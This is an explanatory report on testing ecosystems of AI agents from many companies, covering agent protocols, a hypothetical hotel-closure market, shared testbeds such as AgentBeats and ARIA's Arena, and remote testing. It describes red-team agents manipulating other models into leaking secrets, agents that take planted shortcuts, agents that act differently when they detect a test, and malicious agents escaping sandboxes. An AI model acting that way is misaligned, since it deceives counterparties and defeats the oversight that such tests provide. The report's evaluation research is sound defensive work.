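# Simulating Ecosystems of AI Agents from Many Companies

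## Why no single company can test the whole ecosystem

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, instructions and data that let it act on someone's behalf. It reads the situation, takes an action such as a search or a booking, reads the result, and repeats. The scaffold is everything in an agent except the model: the control loop, the system prompt (standing instructions from the company behind the agent), the tools, the memory and the filters. Engineers also call some or all of this the harness. A provider is a company that builds or runs agents, and a principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. When two agents deal with each other for different principals, each is the other's counterparty agent.

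Agents from different companies have begun to share markets. By late August 2026, Google's AI Mode was completing hotel bookings with ten partners in the United States (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout*). A population of such agents can behave in ways that no member shows when it runs alone, so the sensible precaution is to put many agents into an artificial market, disturb it, and observe what happens. But an accurate simulation needs the actual agents, which belong to competitors who keep their models, software and user data private.

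### How agents from different companies connect

Most connections use two open protocols. MCP (Model Context Protocol) links an agent to tools and data, and A2A (Agent2Agent) carries messages and tasks between agents. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an exchange in which one agent publishes a card, a small file at a fixed web address that lists its skills and how to reach it. Another agent sends it a task, follows the task through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed", and collects the result. The card doesn't reveal the agent's model, tools, memory or plan, because A2A is designed for agents that can't see inside each other. A company can therefore trade with another company's agent for months and learn only what that agent did.

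MCP is much more widely adopted than A2A. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits. Ghumare counts more than 150 organisations that back A2A, but backing a protocol takes less effort than using it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Twenty supported MCP, and six, all business platforms, supported A2A.

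Neither protocol ensures that two agents interpret a message the same way. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 agent protocols and found good support for delivering and parsing messages but little for checking what they mean. For example, a request to book a flight to Springfield can arrive intact, but nothing in the protocol prompts the receiving agent to ask which Springfield. Two agents can therefore each pass a conformance test and still book a flight to the wrong city.

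### Three levels of common governance

How much anyone can test depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute report prepared for the Australian government, sorts deployments by the least governance that any two of their agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. For example, a hotel chain whose booking agent hands requests to its own housekeeping agent can copy the whole system into a sandbox and try to break it there. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. The participants negotiate these rules, or a mediator such as a marketplace sets them. Each organisation still governs its own agents and has no access to the others'. In open environments, nobody governs the whole. An agent that searches the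 web for a cheap room deals with counterparties no one vouches for, and Reid and colleagues advise treating all of them as possibly hostile.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Gradient Institute report, covers only systems controlled by one organisation. It concludes that even then, a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe, because errors pass from one agent to the next and similar models share blind spots. A single organisation can address this by testing the assembled system. When several organisations are involved, no participant can do so, because it cannot inspect the others' agents or load them into its own sandbox. The 2026 report calls this the joint evaluation gap.

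Reid and colleagues want shared agreements to make joint testing compulsory. Where no agreement exists, they suggest that an organisation build plausible counterparties itself, perhaps from copies of its own agent. They concede that the results then depend heavily on what the organisation assumed about everyone else.

So far, the gap is more a predicted problem than a documented cause of accidents. Reid and colleagues, who spoke with Australian industry in mid-2026, report that organisations rarely connect agents to one another deliberately, and that most public-facing agents do narrow jobs behind strict guardrails. The software company Pactum runs agents that negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. Change is faster on the buying side. Mastercard launched a payment service for agents in Australia in January 2026, and consumers can send an agent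 shopping without anyone's permission.

### A failure that appears only in combination

Separately built tools for agents can already interfere with each other. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes tools or agents that are reasonable individually but make the whole system less effective when they are present together. The effects range from extra steps and higher costs to failure of the task.

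Their example starts with Magentic-One, Microsoft's team of agents, which can write code, use a terminal, browse the web and read files. Suppose a developer adds an agent with access to GitHub, the code-hosting site, through MCP. The team now has three routes to the same repository: the browser, the terminal and the MCP tool. Switching to another branch of the code in the browser leaves the terminal on the old branch, and permission to act through the MCP tool doesn't carry over to the browser. Agents that could each finish the job alone can lose track of the job's state when they work together.

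That example is a thought experiment, but the researchers also launched and inspected 1,470 MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) from two public registries. They found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool. The name "search" appeared on 32 servers. A server with a tool called "search" can pass all of its developer's tests, but if an agent uses two such servers, the result depends on a third company's software. OpenAI's developer kit stops with an error, while Anthropic's Claude Code adds a prefix to each name and continues.

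Output length causes similar problems. Half of the tools that the researchers could call returned 98 tokens (word fragments) or fewer, but one returned 557,766 on average. That is more than the 400,000 tokens GPT-5 can read at once, but within GPT-4.1's limit of one million. Whether the tool works therefore depends on which model is used, which the tool's developer neither chooses nor sees. Error reporting was also poor. A language model acting as judge found errors in 3,536 of the 5,983 results that came back without an error flag.

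Microsoft inspected the servers one at a time, so these figures count conditions that could cause interference, not actual failures. The models are also from 2025, and Microsoft expects newer generations to cope better with very large sets of tools, which it says cut some models' performance by up to 85 per cent. Better models will not remove name collisions, which occur when servers give different tools the same name. Microsoft asked for formal namespaces in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to fix this, but the changes announced with the protocol's July 2026 version do not include them.

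### A hotel closes

In a hypothetical market, travellers in a city book hotel rooms through agents from four providers, A, B, C and D, which hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the market. A large hotel closes without warning and cancels 5,000 bookings, so 5,000 agents start looking for another room: 2,000 from A, 1,500 from B, 1,000 from C and 500 from D. The other hotels have 3,000 rooms free.

Provider A has prepared for such a day. It tested 2,000 of its agents against a copy of the market, and every guest got a room, with 1,000 rooms left over. B, C and D ran the same test with their own agents and got rooms for all their guests too. But no test included the other providers' agents, and on the day itself, when all four providers' agents compete for the same rooms, 2,000 guests are left without one.

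A more careful provider would run 5,000 copies of its own agent instead of 2,000. This would reveal the shortage, but it assumes that every other company's agents behave like A's. Suppose that D's agents each reserve three refundable rooms while they wait for their principals to choose. Then 500 agents, a tenth of the market, take 1,500 rooms, half of all those left. A could not have discovered this by testing its own agents, because the behavior comes from D's scaffold.

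Prices may make it worse. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which many buyers' agents respond to the same signal and all switch to the cheapest seller. That seller raises its price, the agents all move to the next-cheapest, and the cycle repeats. They group such cases under "destabilising dynamics". Their evidence is by analogy, chiefly with the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms that used no language models contributed to a brief loss of about a trillion dollars in the value of American shares. It would be useful to simulate whether hotel-booking agents would behave this way.

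### What the outcome depends on

The whole problem fits into two lines:

*Y* = *F*(*B*₁, *B*₂, *B*₃, *B*₄; *E*; *w*)

*B*ₖ = *b*(*M*ₖ, *S*ₖ, *I*ₖ, *U*ₖ, *V*ₖ)

*Y* is the outcome that matters, such as the number of guests without a bed at midnight. Each *B*ₖ is what one provider's agents would do in any situation they might face. The environment *E* consists of the hotels, the booking site, and the rules on prices and cancellations. (If a hotel has its own agent, that agent adds another *B*.) The mix *w* gives each provider's share, here 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The second line breaks a behaviour down into the model *M*, the scaffold *S*, the instructions *I* from the principal, the user data *U*, and the version *V* in service that day.

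Each of the four providers tested alone and got *Y* = 0, so the weighted average of their results is also 0, but the true answer was 2,000. *F* is not an average of those results because one agent's booking changes the market for the next agent, and that effect cannot be calculated from separate tests.

A tester also has to repeat each experiment, because language models' output varies from run to run, which makes *Y* a spread of results. The number of runs multiplies with the number of versions in use. If each of the four providers has three versions in use, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and twenty repetitions of each make 1,620 runs.

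How much does the scaffold matter, as against the model? This is worth knowing, since anybody can buy access to many of the models and hardly anybody can obtain the scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks it often matters more. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on a set of programming tasks inside a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent inside Claude Code. That gap of 9.5 points is about twice the 4.9 points that separated six leading models inside the standard scaffold. Zhang and colleagues write the score as a function of both parts and split its variation into three terms:

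total variation = model + scaffold + interaction

The interaction term causes the difficulty, because it means the same scaffold change helps one model more than another. When developers added a search helper to a scaffold and changed nothing else, two models swapped places in the ranking.

Other measurements suggest that the scaffold's effect depends on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how far different scaffolds agree on which models are best, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on one benchmark but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, though the uncertainty around that low figure is wide. OnlineMind2Web is a set of website tasks, so it is the closer of the two to hotel booking. *BAITBENCH* (2026) counted how often agents took a planted shortcut instead of doing the work. Moving two models from their own scaffolds to a common one shifted their rates by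 about five points in opposite directions, with no significant effect. A model's tendency to cheat may therefore stay much the same across scaffolds, while its skill at using websites may depend on the scaffold. Two models are weak evidence for that, and none of these tests had agents competing for the same hotel rooms.

Reporters for Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026) connected apps from companies such as Booking.com and Expedia to Claude and ChatGPT. Claude used its travel apps with little friction. ChatGPT at first replied that it could not use apps that were already connected, and needed more prompting. A travel company that had tested its app only with Claude would have learned little about how the app worked for customers using ChatGPT. Skift calls the result a snapshot, and either assistant may have changed since.

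### Who can see or change what

Different parties hold different terms of the two equations, and no one holds them all.

| | Provider | Marketplace operator | Regulator | Academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses its own; trains it only if it is also a model developer | Sees only what agents declare | Can ask, where the law allows | Can buy access to many |
| Scaffold | Sees and changes its own | Sees only its effects | Can ask, where the law allows | Can read the open-source ones |
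| Instructions and user data | Sees its own users', within privacy limits | Sees what agents send to the site | Seldom, and under privacy law | Needs volunteers or invented users |
| Version | Knows its own | Knows if agents declare it | Can ask, where the law allows | Knows announced releases |
| Environment | Sees what the site shows it | Sees and changes most of it | Can change the rules | Can build a copy |
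| Mix of agents | Knows its own numbers | Sees traffic, often without its origin | Can collect figures | Relies on estimates |

The provider's column overstates what many providers have. HubSpot, a business-software company, sells an agent builder called Breeze, which runs on OpenAI's models and which customers configure themselves. Staufer and colleagues observe that the platform and the business customer make such agents jointly, and neither fully knows what the other contributed. HubSpot therefore could not supply a complete Breeze agent for a joint test even if it wanted to.

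The marketplace operator owns the environment and handles every request, but it has to guess at the mix, *w*, if it cannot tell agents from people or one provider's agents from another's. Of the 30 agents in the Index, only seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could use to verify them, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

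Regulators and academics begin with the little that companies publish. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in the Index, and 23 of the 30 agents were fully closed products. Nearly all of the agents ran on models from three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. A university can buy access to those models, but not to the scaffolds around them or to data such as the travel histories of a million users.

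### Four questions about any test

A complete test isn't feasible, so every available test is partial. These tests fail in different ways, and it helps to ask the same four questions about each.

Fidelity is how closely an agent in the test behaves like the one in use, and it has to hold under the conditions being tested. If D's agent reserves three rooms at once in a rush, an imitation that never does so is no use for testing a rush, even if it books just as D's agent does in a quiet week.

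Coverage is the share of the real agent population, or of its interactions, that the test represents. These two shares can differ widely. Provider A's agents make up 40 per cent of the hotel market, but if agents meet at random, both agents in an encounter come from A only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of the time. A and B together would cover 70 per cent of agents and 49 per cent of encounters, while D alone would cover 1 per cent of encounters. A provider with a small share may still have agents whose habits decide the outcome, as D did.

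A test is current if the versions it used are still in use. If company C replaces its model the week after a joint exercise, the results describe the market as it was before that change.

Visibility is how much of the agents' messages, actions and reasoning the tester can observe. A tester who sees only the final bookings learns that 2,000 guests didn't get rooms. The tester needs the record of requests to find out that D's reservations blocked the rooms, and perhaps also the reasoning of D's agents to find out why they made those reservations.

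These aims conflict with one another and with keeping costs down. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, describes experimental work on the safety of multi-agent systems as "bottlenecked" by the need for realistic and reproducible testbeds. It calls for environments that have a realistic number of agents and capture how the most advanced agents behave, along with a principled account of when their results hold in the real world. It acknowledges the trade-off between scale and fidelity, and suggests training smaller models to reproduce the behaviour of large ones as one way to ease it.

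A tester can bring other companies' agents, or substitutes for them, into a simulation in six ways. In a shared testbed, several owners enter their agents into a common test environment. Owners who will not hand over their agents can instead connect them to the test from their own machines. Companies can also share records of what their agents did, from which a tester reconstructs how the population behaves. A stand-in is a fixed, published agent that plays the counterparty in everyone's tests. A rebuilt agent resembles a particular competitor's agent more closely, because it runs that competitor's publicly sold model inside the tester's own scaffold. An imitation is an agent, usually small and cheap, that the tester trains or writes to copy another agent's observed behaviour.

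## Shared testbeds to which companies bring their own agents

The simplest way to find out what D's agents do in a rush is to have D bring them. In a shared testbed, providers A, B, C and D each enter their own booking agents into one copy of the hotel market. An organiser then closes the large hotel and counts the guests left without a room. The record of the test shows that D's agents reserve three rooms each, so nobody has to guess.

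Testing against the actual counterparty can make a large difference. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had one AI model try to manipulate another into breaking a rule of its task, with up to 15 attempts. They saved the messages from 62 successful runs and resent them unchanged to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The messages worked in 67.2 per cent of trials against the model they had originally manipulated, but in only 11.8 per cent against the other two. A tester with access to just one of the three models would have learned little about the others' weak points.

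### From registration to results

AgentBeats, a public testing platform from the University of California, Berkeley, is an example of how most of the steps work. *AgentBeats* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) builds each test around a judge agent, a program that holds the tasks, the environment and the scoring rules, sends work to the entrants and marks what they return. The judge agent may mark with a language model or with fixed rules alone.

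To register an agent, its owner packs it into a container image, a file that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The platform then issues an identifier. In the AgentBeats tutorial, the benchmark's author registers the judge agent the same way. A market test should also record the exact version of each model and scaffold. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that tests of coding agents rarely control for the scaffold's version, so when quality changes, nobody can tell whether the scaffold or the model caused the change.

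The entrants also need a common way to receive tasks and use tools. On AgentBeats, agents receive tasks over A2A and use tools through MCP. In the hotel test, A's agent would receive a request for a room as an A2A task and reach the copy of the booking site through MCP.

A short text file describes the scenario. The tutorial's sample lists one judge agent, one entrant, an airline setting and three tasks. For the hotel market, the file would set the number of rooms, the minute the hotel closes, the number of agents from each provider and the time the test stops.

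The result can depend on how many attempts a test allows. When Jain and colleagues scored only the first attempt, manipulation succeeded against the three models in 0 to 1 per cent of cases. Over 15 attempts it succeeded in 7.9 to 16.8 per cent, and the rate was still rising at the end. In a smaller trial, manipulation succeeded in 57.4 per cent of cases when models started afresh at each attempt, compared with 31.5 per cent when they remembered the earlier attempts. If booking agents in service remember which hotel cancelled on them an hour ago, the agents in the test must remember it too.

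The organiser supplies play money and mock tools so that the test doesn't book real rooms. Researchers who build negotiating software have done this for years. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes a league in which each agent manages a factory in a simulated supply chain. The agent negotiates price and quantity with several suppliers or customers at once, pays a penalty if it fails to deliver, and is ranked by accumulated profit. A hotel test similarly needs a budget for each guest, a price for each room and a charge for cancelling. The charge is important because D's agents can hold three rooms each only while holding them is free.

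The judge agent keeps a log during the run. Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, built a judge agent on AgentBeats that records the correct answer, the agent's answer, the time taken and the type of any failure for every case. It distinguishes between timeouts, crashes and answers it could not read. In the hotel market, all three failures leave a guest without a room, and only the log shows that the cause was not a shortage of rooms. Final scores can also hide misconduct. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* warns that an agent can pass by using a shortcut, or take a dangerous action on the way to a good score.

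AgentBeats runs the test on GitHub's servers, which turn the judge agent's output into a results file. If the benchmark's author approves the file, the scores appear on a public leaderboard. Rival companies might prefer to share less with each other. An organiser could publish only the number of stranded guests, give each provider the log of its own agents, and keep the full record for itself and perhaps a regulator.

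### One interface in place of many

Testing needed a new platform because most benchmarks come with their own scaffold, into which a tester plugs a model. This works for comparing models, but a company's product already has a scaffold, so its engineers have to take the product apart to fit the benchmark. The AgentBeats documentation gives the example of a product that may need ten adaptations to run on ten benchmarks. At that rate, four providers would need forty adaptations. If each provider and each benchmark's author instead adapted once to a common interface, the total would be fourteen.

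Fewer adaptations also make the tested agent less likely to differ from the one customers use. According to the documentation, results directly reflect performance in production, but this is true only if the owner enters the production agent with its usual tools, memory and data. Many owners would also have to write an adapter first, because few of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined supported A2A.

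A company may also be unwilling to hand over its agent. Liu and colleagues identify five modes of operation that adapt standard tests to practical limits on openness, privacy and reproducibility. These aims can conflict. If every agent runs from a published image, anyone can repeat the test under the same conditions, but few companies would publish a commercial product that way. A judge agent needs only an A2A connection, so a company could instead keep its agent on its own servers and respond over the network, but it could then change the agent between runs without anyone noticing. Sealed packages and trusted hardware are attempts to provide both privacy and reproducibility.

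Liu and colleagues tested the platform in a five-month competition. Participants first built judge agents. Others then built agents to take on a selection of the best judges and compete on public leaderboards, as Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) describes. Berkeley RDI, the research centre that hosted the competition, offered over $1 million in prizes, cloud credits and other resources, and reported more than 1,300 teams by early January 2026. The competition produced 298 judge agents in 12 categories and 467 subject agents, which take the tests. This is good evidence that one interface can serve very different benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that companies would bring their products, because the entries came from independent participants who built agents for the competition.

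Liu and colleagues also ran a controlled study of coding agents. Scores obtained through judge agents agreed with the public record, and the study added head-to-head comparisons that the record lacked. So turning a benchmark into a judge agent need not distort its results. But agreement with earlier benchmark scores can't show whether the tested agent behaves like the product.

The study also yielded some lessons about agent design, and other work on the platform suggests how much design matters. Ni and colleagues gave 203 logic problems to two agents running on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. One reasoned step by step in words and got 73.89 per cent right. The other translated each problem into a short program, ran it through a logic solver, and got 86.70 per cent right. A testbed that accepted only models and supplied its own scaffold would not have revealed this difference of almost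 13 percentage points.

### How often the agents meet

Most agent tests, including many that advertise a contest, never put two entrants in the same environment. *CoArena* (2026), for example, stages "battles" in which two agents receive the same task on separate virtual machines. A judge then watches both recordings without knowing which agent is which and picks a winner. Because the agents work separately, neither can, for instance, book a room that the other wanted. Repeated battles could show which agent books better, but not what happens when agents compete for too few rooms.

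AgentBeats can also put two entrants in the same test. Its tutorial includes a debate in which one entrant argues for a motion and another argues against it. But the competition's totals count judge agents and subject agents, so we can't tell from them how many tests put two owners' entries into the same run. A judge agent and an entrant usually have different owners, but the judge agent examines the entrant and doesn't compete for anything.

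In Security Arena, which Jain and colleagues organised on AgentBeats in March and April 2026, entrants' agents competed against each other. Participants submitted 21 attackers and 20 defenders, and the organisers added one of each. An attacker had up to ten rounds to make a defender break a rule, for example by revealing a secret that the organisers had invented. The final scoring covered 18,422 battles. The organisers removed 838 in which the defender's infrastructure had failed, and attackers won 3,439 of the remaining 17,584, or about one in five.

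Every entrant used the same model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, so only the scaffolds differed. The attackers' success rate varied by 26.5 percentage points across defending scaffolds and by 23.3 points across attacking scaffolds. This supports the case for bringing whole agents. But two-agent battles on a single model don't show how agents on different models interact or how agents behave in a market.

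The negotiation competition comes closer to a market of agents from many owners. In 2025 it drew 42 teams, 20 of which qualified for the supply-chain league, where many agents trade at once and each deal changes what is left for the others. The competition has brought together different owners' agents since 2010, and the organisers publish all the code. However, the agents are mostly conventional programs. One league's joint winner used a search tree, another used reinforcement learning, and Aydoğan and colleagues mention language models only as something for future editions. The competition shows that a many-owner market is practical to run, but gives little idea of how agents built on GPT or Claude would behave in one.

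### The Scaling Trust Arena

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, is building a testbed closer to the hotel problem. The testbed, called the Arena, will be a physical space in the UK where AI agents run organisations in a small economy, according to *Scaling Trust*, which describes ARIA's programme of nearly £50 million. The agents will trade with one another, make payments, run machinery and sell real goods and services. Some teams will try to make their organisations succeed, while red teams will earn rewards for exposing weaknesses.

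ARIA's partners are Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. Andon Labs already runs Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents share a simulated economy and can bargain or collude. The Scaling Trust Arena has no results yet because ARIA plans to open it in early 2027.

ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), issued in March to find a builder, gives the fullest account of the design. It distinguishes benchmarks, which an agent can take alone, from challenges, which require live interaction with other agents. In a challenge, each agent receives a task and a set of security policies, such as a rule against disclosing certain data. When the session ends, the agent gets a utility score for whether it completed the task and a security score for whether it followed its policies.

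Both scores are necessary because an agent could avoid leaking secrets by refusing to talk to anyone, but then it couldn't book a room. Security Arena's organisers made a similar check by also giving the defenders ordinary requests. The median team's defender answered 96.6 per cent of them helpfully at the first attempt.

Red-team agents in the Arena will simply try to make the other agent break its policies. ARIA intends to enter a basic agent and a basic red team, which gives newcomers something to play against. In the March document, ARIA earmarked £10 million to build and run the Arena over three years. It also tentatively proposed prizes of £250,000 a quarter across the active challenges and £1 million for each season.

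In March, ARIA expected to launch a digital Arena in October 2026 and add machines later. It now describes a physical space that opens in 2027. Other details, including the prizes, may also have changed.

Two of ARIA's March decisions would suit a test of many companies' agents. ARIA did not want to prescribe an architecture or a single protocol, and it did not want to host the agents, so a company could take part without handing over its software. A third decision may keep companies away, because ARIA wants anyone to be able to read the results, eventually including the transcripts. Researchers could then read the agents' messages, but competitors could also use them to learn how low a company's agent will go on price.

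### When governments test together

Government institutes have also shared the work of testing agents. *International joint testing exercise*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a joint test with participants from eight countries and the European Commission. Several institutes tested the same models and compared methods, but no agent interacted with another institute's agent.

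Singapore led one half of the exercise, which tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes ran two models through about 1,500 tasks with about 1,200 tools, in nine languages. The UK led the other half, in which testers gave two open models hacking problems and varied settings such as the number of attempts and the amount of text each model could produce. The institutes withheld the models' names. They used a simple scaffold with few guardrails in the fraud and leakage tests to expose the models' basic faults, not to reproduce any company's product.

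In the exercise, two other models judged the agents' conduct in the fraud and leakage tests, and people checked their verdicts. One judge disagreed with the people about 23 per cent of the time and the other about 28 per cent. In most languages the judges were too lenient, because they overlooked nuances and inconsistencies. UK AISI concludes that such judges can give a rough indication but cannot yet reliably replace people. The dataset was small, and newer models may judge better.

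A hotel test can avoid much of this trouble, since counting guests without rooms takes no judgement. But an organiser who also wants to know whether agents misled guests about cancellation terms would need a judge. If that judge erred as often as those two did, between 2,300 and 2,800 of its verdicts on 10,000 conversations would differ from a person's. *CoArena* shows one way to track such errors, which is to send a random share of cases to three judges instead of one and measure how often they agree.

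### How much of the market takes part

Suppose A and B join the testbed and C and D stay away. A and B have 70 per cent of the buyers' agents but, if agents meet at random, only 49 per cent of the pairs. Larger groups fare worse: all three agents in a group of three come from A or B just 0.7³ = 34 per cent of the time. In general, if a share *p* of the agents takes part, the share of encounters among *k* agents that the test can reproduce in full is

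coverage = *p*ᵏ

With ten agents after the same room, it is under 3 per cent.

If C joins as well, participation rises from 70 to 90 per cent and coverage of pairs rises from 49 to 81 per cent, so C adds almost a third of the pairs even though it has only a fifth of the market. Without C, if the hotels have agents too and chains with half of the rooms take part, both agents are real in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35 per cent of encounters between a buyer's agent and a hotel's agent.

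On the day the hotel closes, all 5,000 agents compete at once for 3,000 free rooms, rather than meeting at random. A test with only A's and B's 3,500 agents would leave 500 guests without rooms. The organiser could add copies of A's and B's agents to bring the total to 5,000, which would leave 2,000 guests without rooms. But if D's 500 agents get in first and reserve three rooms each, the other 4,500 agents compete for the remaining 1,500 rooms, and 3,000 guests have no room until D's agents release the spares. A testbed with 70 per cent of the market, even scaled up to the full number of agents, would therefore undercount the guests without rooms by 1,000.

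Even if every provider took part, a test's results would soon be out of date. Say that each of the four providers changes its agent once a month, on a random day. A week after the test, the chance that all four are still running the versions they entered is (23/30)⁴, or about 35 per cent. For most of the year, the results of a yearly test would therefore describe versions that are no longer in use. A standing testbed that starts a new run for each new version would stay more current. AgentBeats already starts a run whenever someone submits a new scenario file, and ARIA plans continuous entry with a snapshot each quarter.

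### Entries built for the test

Competitions attract agents that their builders have tuned to win. *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026) describes an agent that had played 42,917 games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion by 1 September. Its developers charted its competition rating against the changes they made to its strategy. In the bargaining game, the agent chose its approach based on the time horizon, how fast delay reduced the value of a deal, and how the opponent behaved. This tuning is sensible for a competition, but the resulting agent would be a poor guide to how a travel company's agent negotiates a late checkout.

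The negotiation competition shows the same tendency. For the second year in a row, the winners of both supply-chain tracks relied on rules specific to the game and did little complex modelling of their opponents. The game's mechanics had not changed since 2024, and entrants could study earlier agents' code. In one track, the previous year's winner was still at the top, though four agents finished almost level.

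A company in a safety test might tune its entry the other way. D could tell its agents to reserve only one room each during the exercise. The testbed would then report 2,000 stranded guests, D would look no worse than anyone else, and the test would miss the behaviour it was meant to find. D could also distort the test unintentionally, because an engineer who strips out user data or switches off a tool that the testbed doesn't support is entering a different agent from the one D normally runs.

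Organisers can keep the scenarios secret, as Jain and colleagues did when they let entrants practise on ten scenarios and scored them on 21 others. ARIA plans to be able to add or retire challenges every quarter, which makes it harder to prepare for a particular one. An organiser can also send the same requests to the entry and to the public product, and ask the company to explain any differences in the responses. Secret scenarios help against a company that trains its agent for the test, but not against one that enters a more careful agent than its public product. Comparing the entry with the product can catch both, but only in situations that arise in ordinary use, so it can miss differences that appear only in rare events, such as a hotel closing.

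Removing the prize would also help. ARIA hopes that its rewards will make secure dealing a winning strategy, which is a good reason to hold a competition. But a stress test needs the agents that customers have now, faults included, so it should report how the market did and not rank the companies.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently in a testbed even if its owner enters the exact product. A language model may detect odd hotel names, guests who all write in the same style or a payment tool that accepts any card number. If it infers that nothing is at stake, it may act more or less carefully than it would in service. UK AISI concluded from the joint exercise that tasks and tools should be realistic, partly to make models less likely to detect that they are in a simulation.

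A realistic testbed is expensive to build, and everything the agents can inspect has to be realistic. An organiser could start with a day of recorded activity from a real booking site, change the names, and keep the ordinary failed searches and slow pages. If providers share their agents' reasoning, the organiser can also compare runs in which agents remark on being in a test with runs in which they don't, although an agent might notice the test without remarking on it.

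The problem probably affects some findings more than others. An agent that knows it is in a test still can't book a room that another agent has taken, so the shortage of 2,000 rooms would appear anyway. Findings about restraint are less reliable, because an agent that believes it is being graded might behave differently when deciding whether to reserve more than it needs or mislead a seller.

### Faults in the testbed

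When every company uses the same test environment, its faults affect all their results. In the hacking half of the institutes' exercise, the two models ran into bugs in the virtual machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. UK AISI notes that the tasks could still be solved by other means, but that the bugs may have made the models look less capable than they were. If the copied booking site double-counts cancellations, all four providers will get the same wrong answer and may take their agreement as confirmation that it is right.

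Security failures would be more serious at a shared testbed than at a single provider, because one break-in could expose every company's agent instead of just one. The testbed also deliberately invites attacks on the agents it holds. ARIA asked bidders to plan for malicious agents that break out of their sandbox, entrants who steal other participants' strategies or code, fake identities on the leaderboard and attempts to knock the service offline.

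*CoArena* limits the damage a misbehaving agent can do by giving every run a fresh virtual machine and blocking connections to private network addresses. Isolation is harder in a market, where agents have to exchange messages and each message could carry an attack, so the organiser has to inspect the messages as well as isolate the machines. To catch ordinary errors, a second team could rebuild the environment from the written specification and repeat some of the runs. If the same agents strand different numbers of guests in the two versions, at least one version is wrong.

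## Tests in which each company keeps its agent to itself

A company that won't hand over its agent can still take part in a joint test. It can keep the agent on its own servers and exchange only messages with the test, or run the agent in private and report what it did. A company that is willing to send out a copy can seal it so that a neutral operator can run it but not read it. It can also ask for a processor that prevents even the machine's owner from reading the agent. Financial firms and electricity companies face a similar problem and have tried two of these arrangements.

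### The agent stays on its owner's servers

AgentBeats also allows remote participation, in which a company gives the organiser a network address instead of an agent. When the large hotel closes in the test market, the organiser's server sends D's agents a message that their guests have no rooms. The agents run on D's machines, with D's model, prompt and memory, and they search and reserve on the copied booking site over the network. The organiser records every message and the time it arrived, and receives nothing else from D.

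Fidelity can be very high, because D can connect the agent its customers use, along with most of the outside services that agent normally calls. Joining is also easy, which should help coverage, and the agent is the current version on the day of the test. But if Tuesday's run leaves 3,000 guests without rooms and Wednesday's leaves 2,400, the organiser can't tell whether chance or an unannounced overnight update caused the difference. Nobody can repeat Tuesday's run once the old version is gone.

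One check is to send D's agent the same request many times before and after the main run, and compare how often it reserves more than one room. Suppose it does so about 10 per cent of the time. To estimate that rate to within two percentage points either way, with 95 per cent confidence, the organiser needs

*n* = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02² ≈ 860 requests

and D has to pay for the model's work on each of them.

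Network delays cause another difficulty. In a rush for rooms, an agent that replies a second late may lose, even if the delay came from a slow connection and not from the agent. The organiser could pause the market, wait for every agent's next action, and carry out the actions in order of how long each agent took to decide, but it would then have to trust each owner to report that time accurately.

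Remote participation also makes the scenario unsuitable for reuse. Every message passes through D's servers, so D can keep a complete copy, and its engineers will expect the closure next time.

### Response rounds at the Bank of England

In response rounds, the companies' systems never connect. A coordinator describes a situation, each company works out its response in private, and the coordinator combines the responses. The combined result changes the situation, and the coordinator describes the new situation to start the next round.

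The Bank of England (2024) used this method to study how the British financial system would react to a sudden market shock. It recruited about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and collect collateral from both. In the ten-business-day scenario, geopolitical tensions made prices fall sharply and a hedge fund defaulted. The firms received daily figures for about 40 market variables.

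In the first round, non-bank firms calculated the damage day by day and explained how they would respond. Banks reported how they would trade and whom they would lend to. The Bank scaled the answers up to the whole market, checked them against its own model, and compared what firms on opposite sides of the same deals expected of each other.

Before the second round, it met the firms to discuss the mismatches. It also made the scenario more severe where the combined answers pointed to strain, for example in corporate bonds, and asked the firms how their plans would change. Most banks then cut the amount of corporate bonds they would buy and hold by at least 20 per cent. The total fell only slightly because a minority kept to their plans or planned to buy more, but it now depended more heavily on the three largest buyers.

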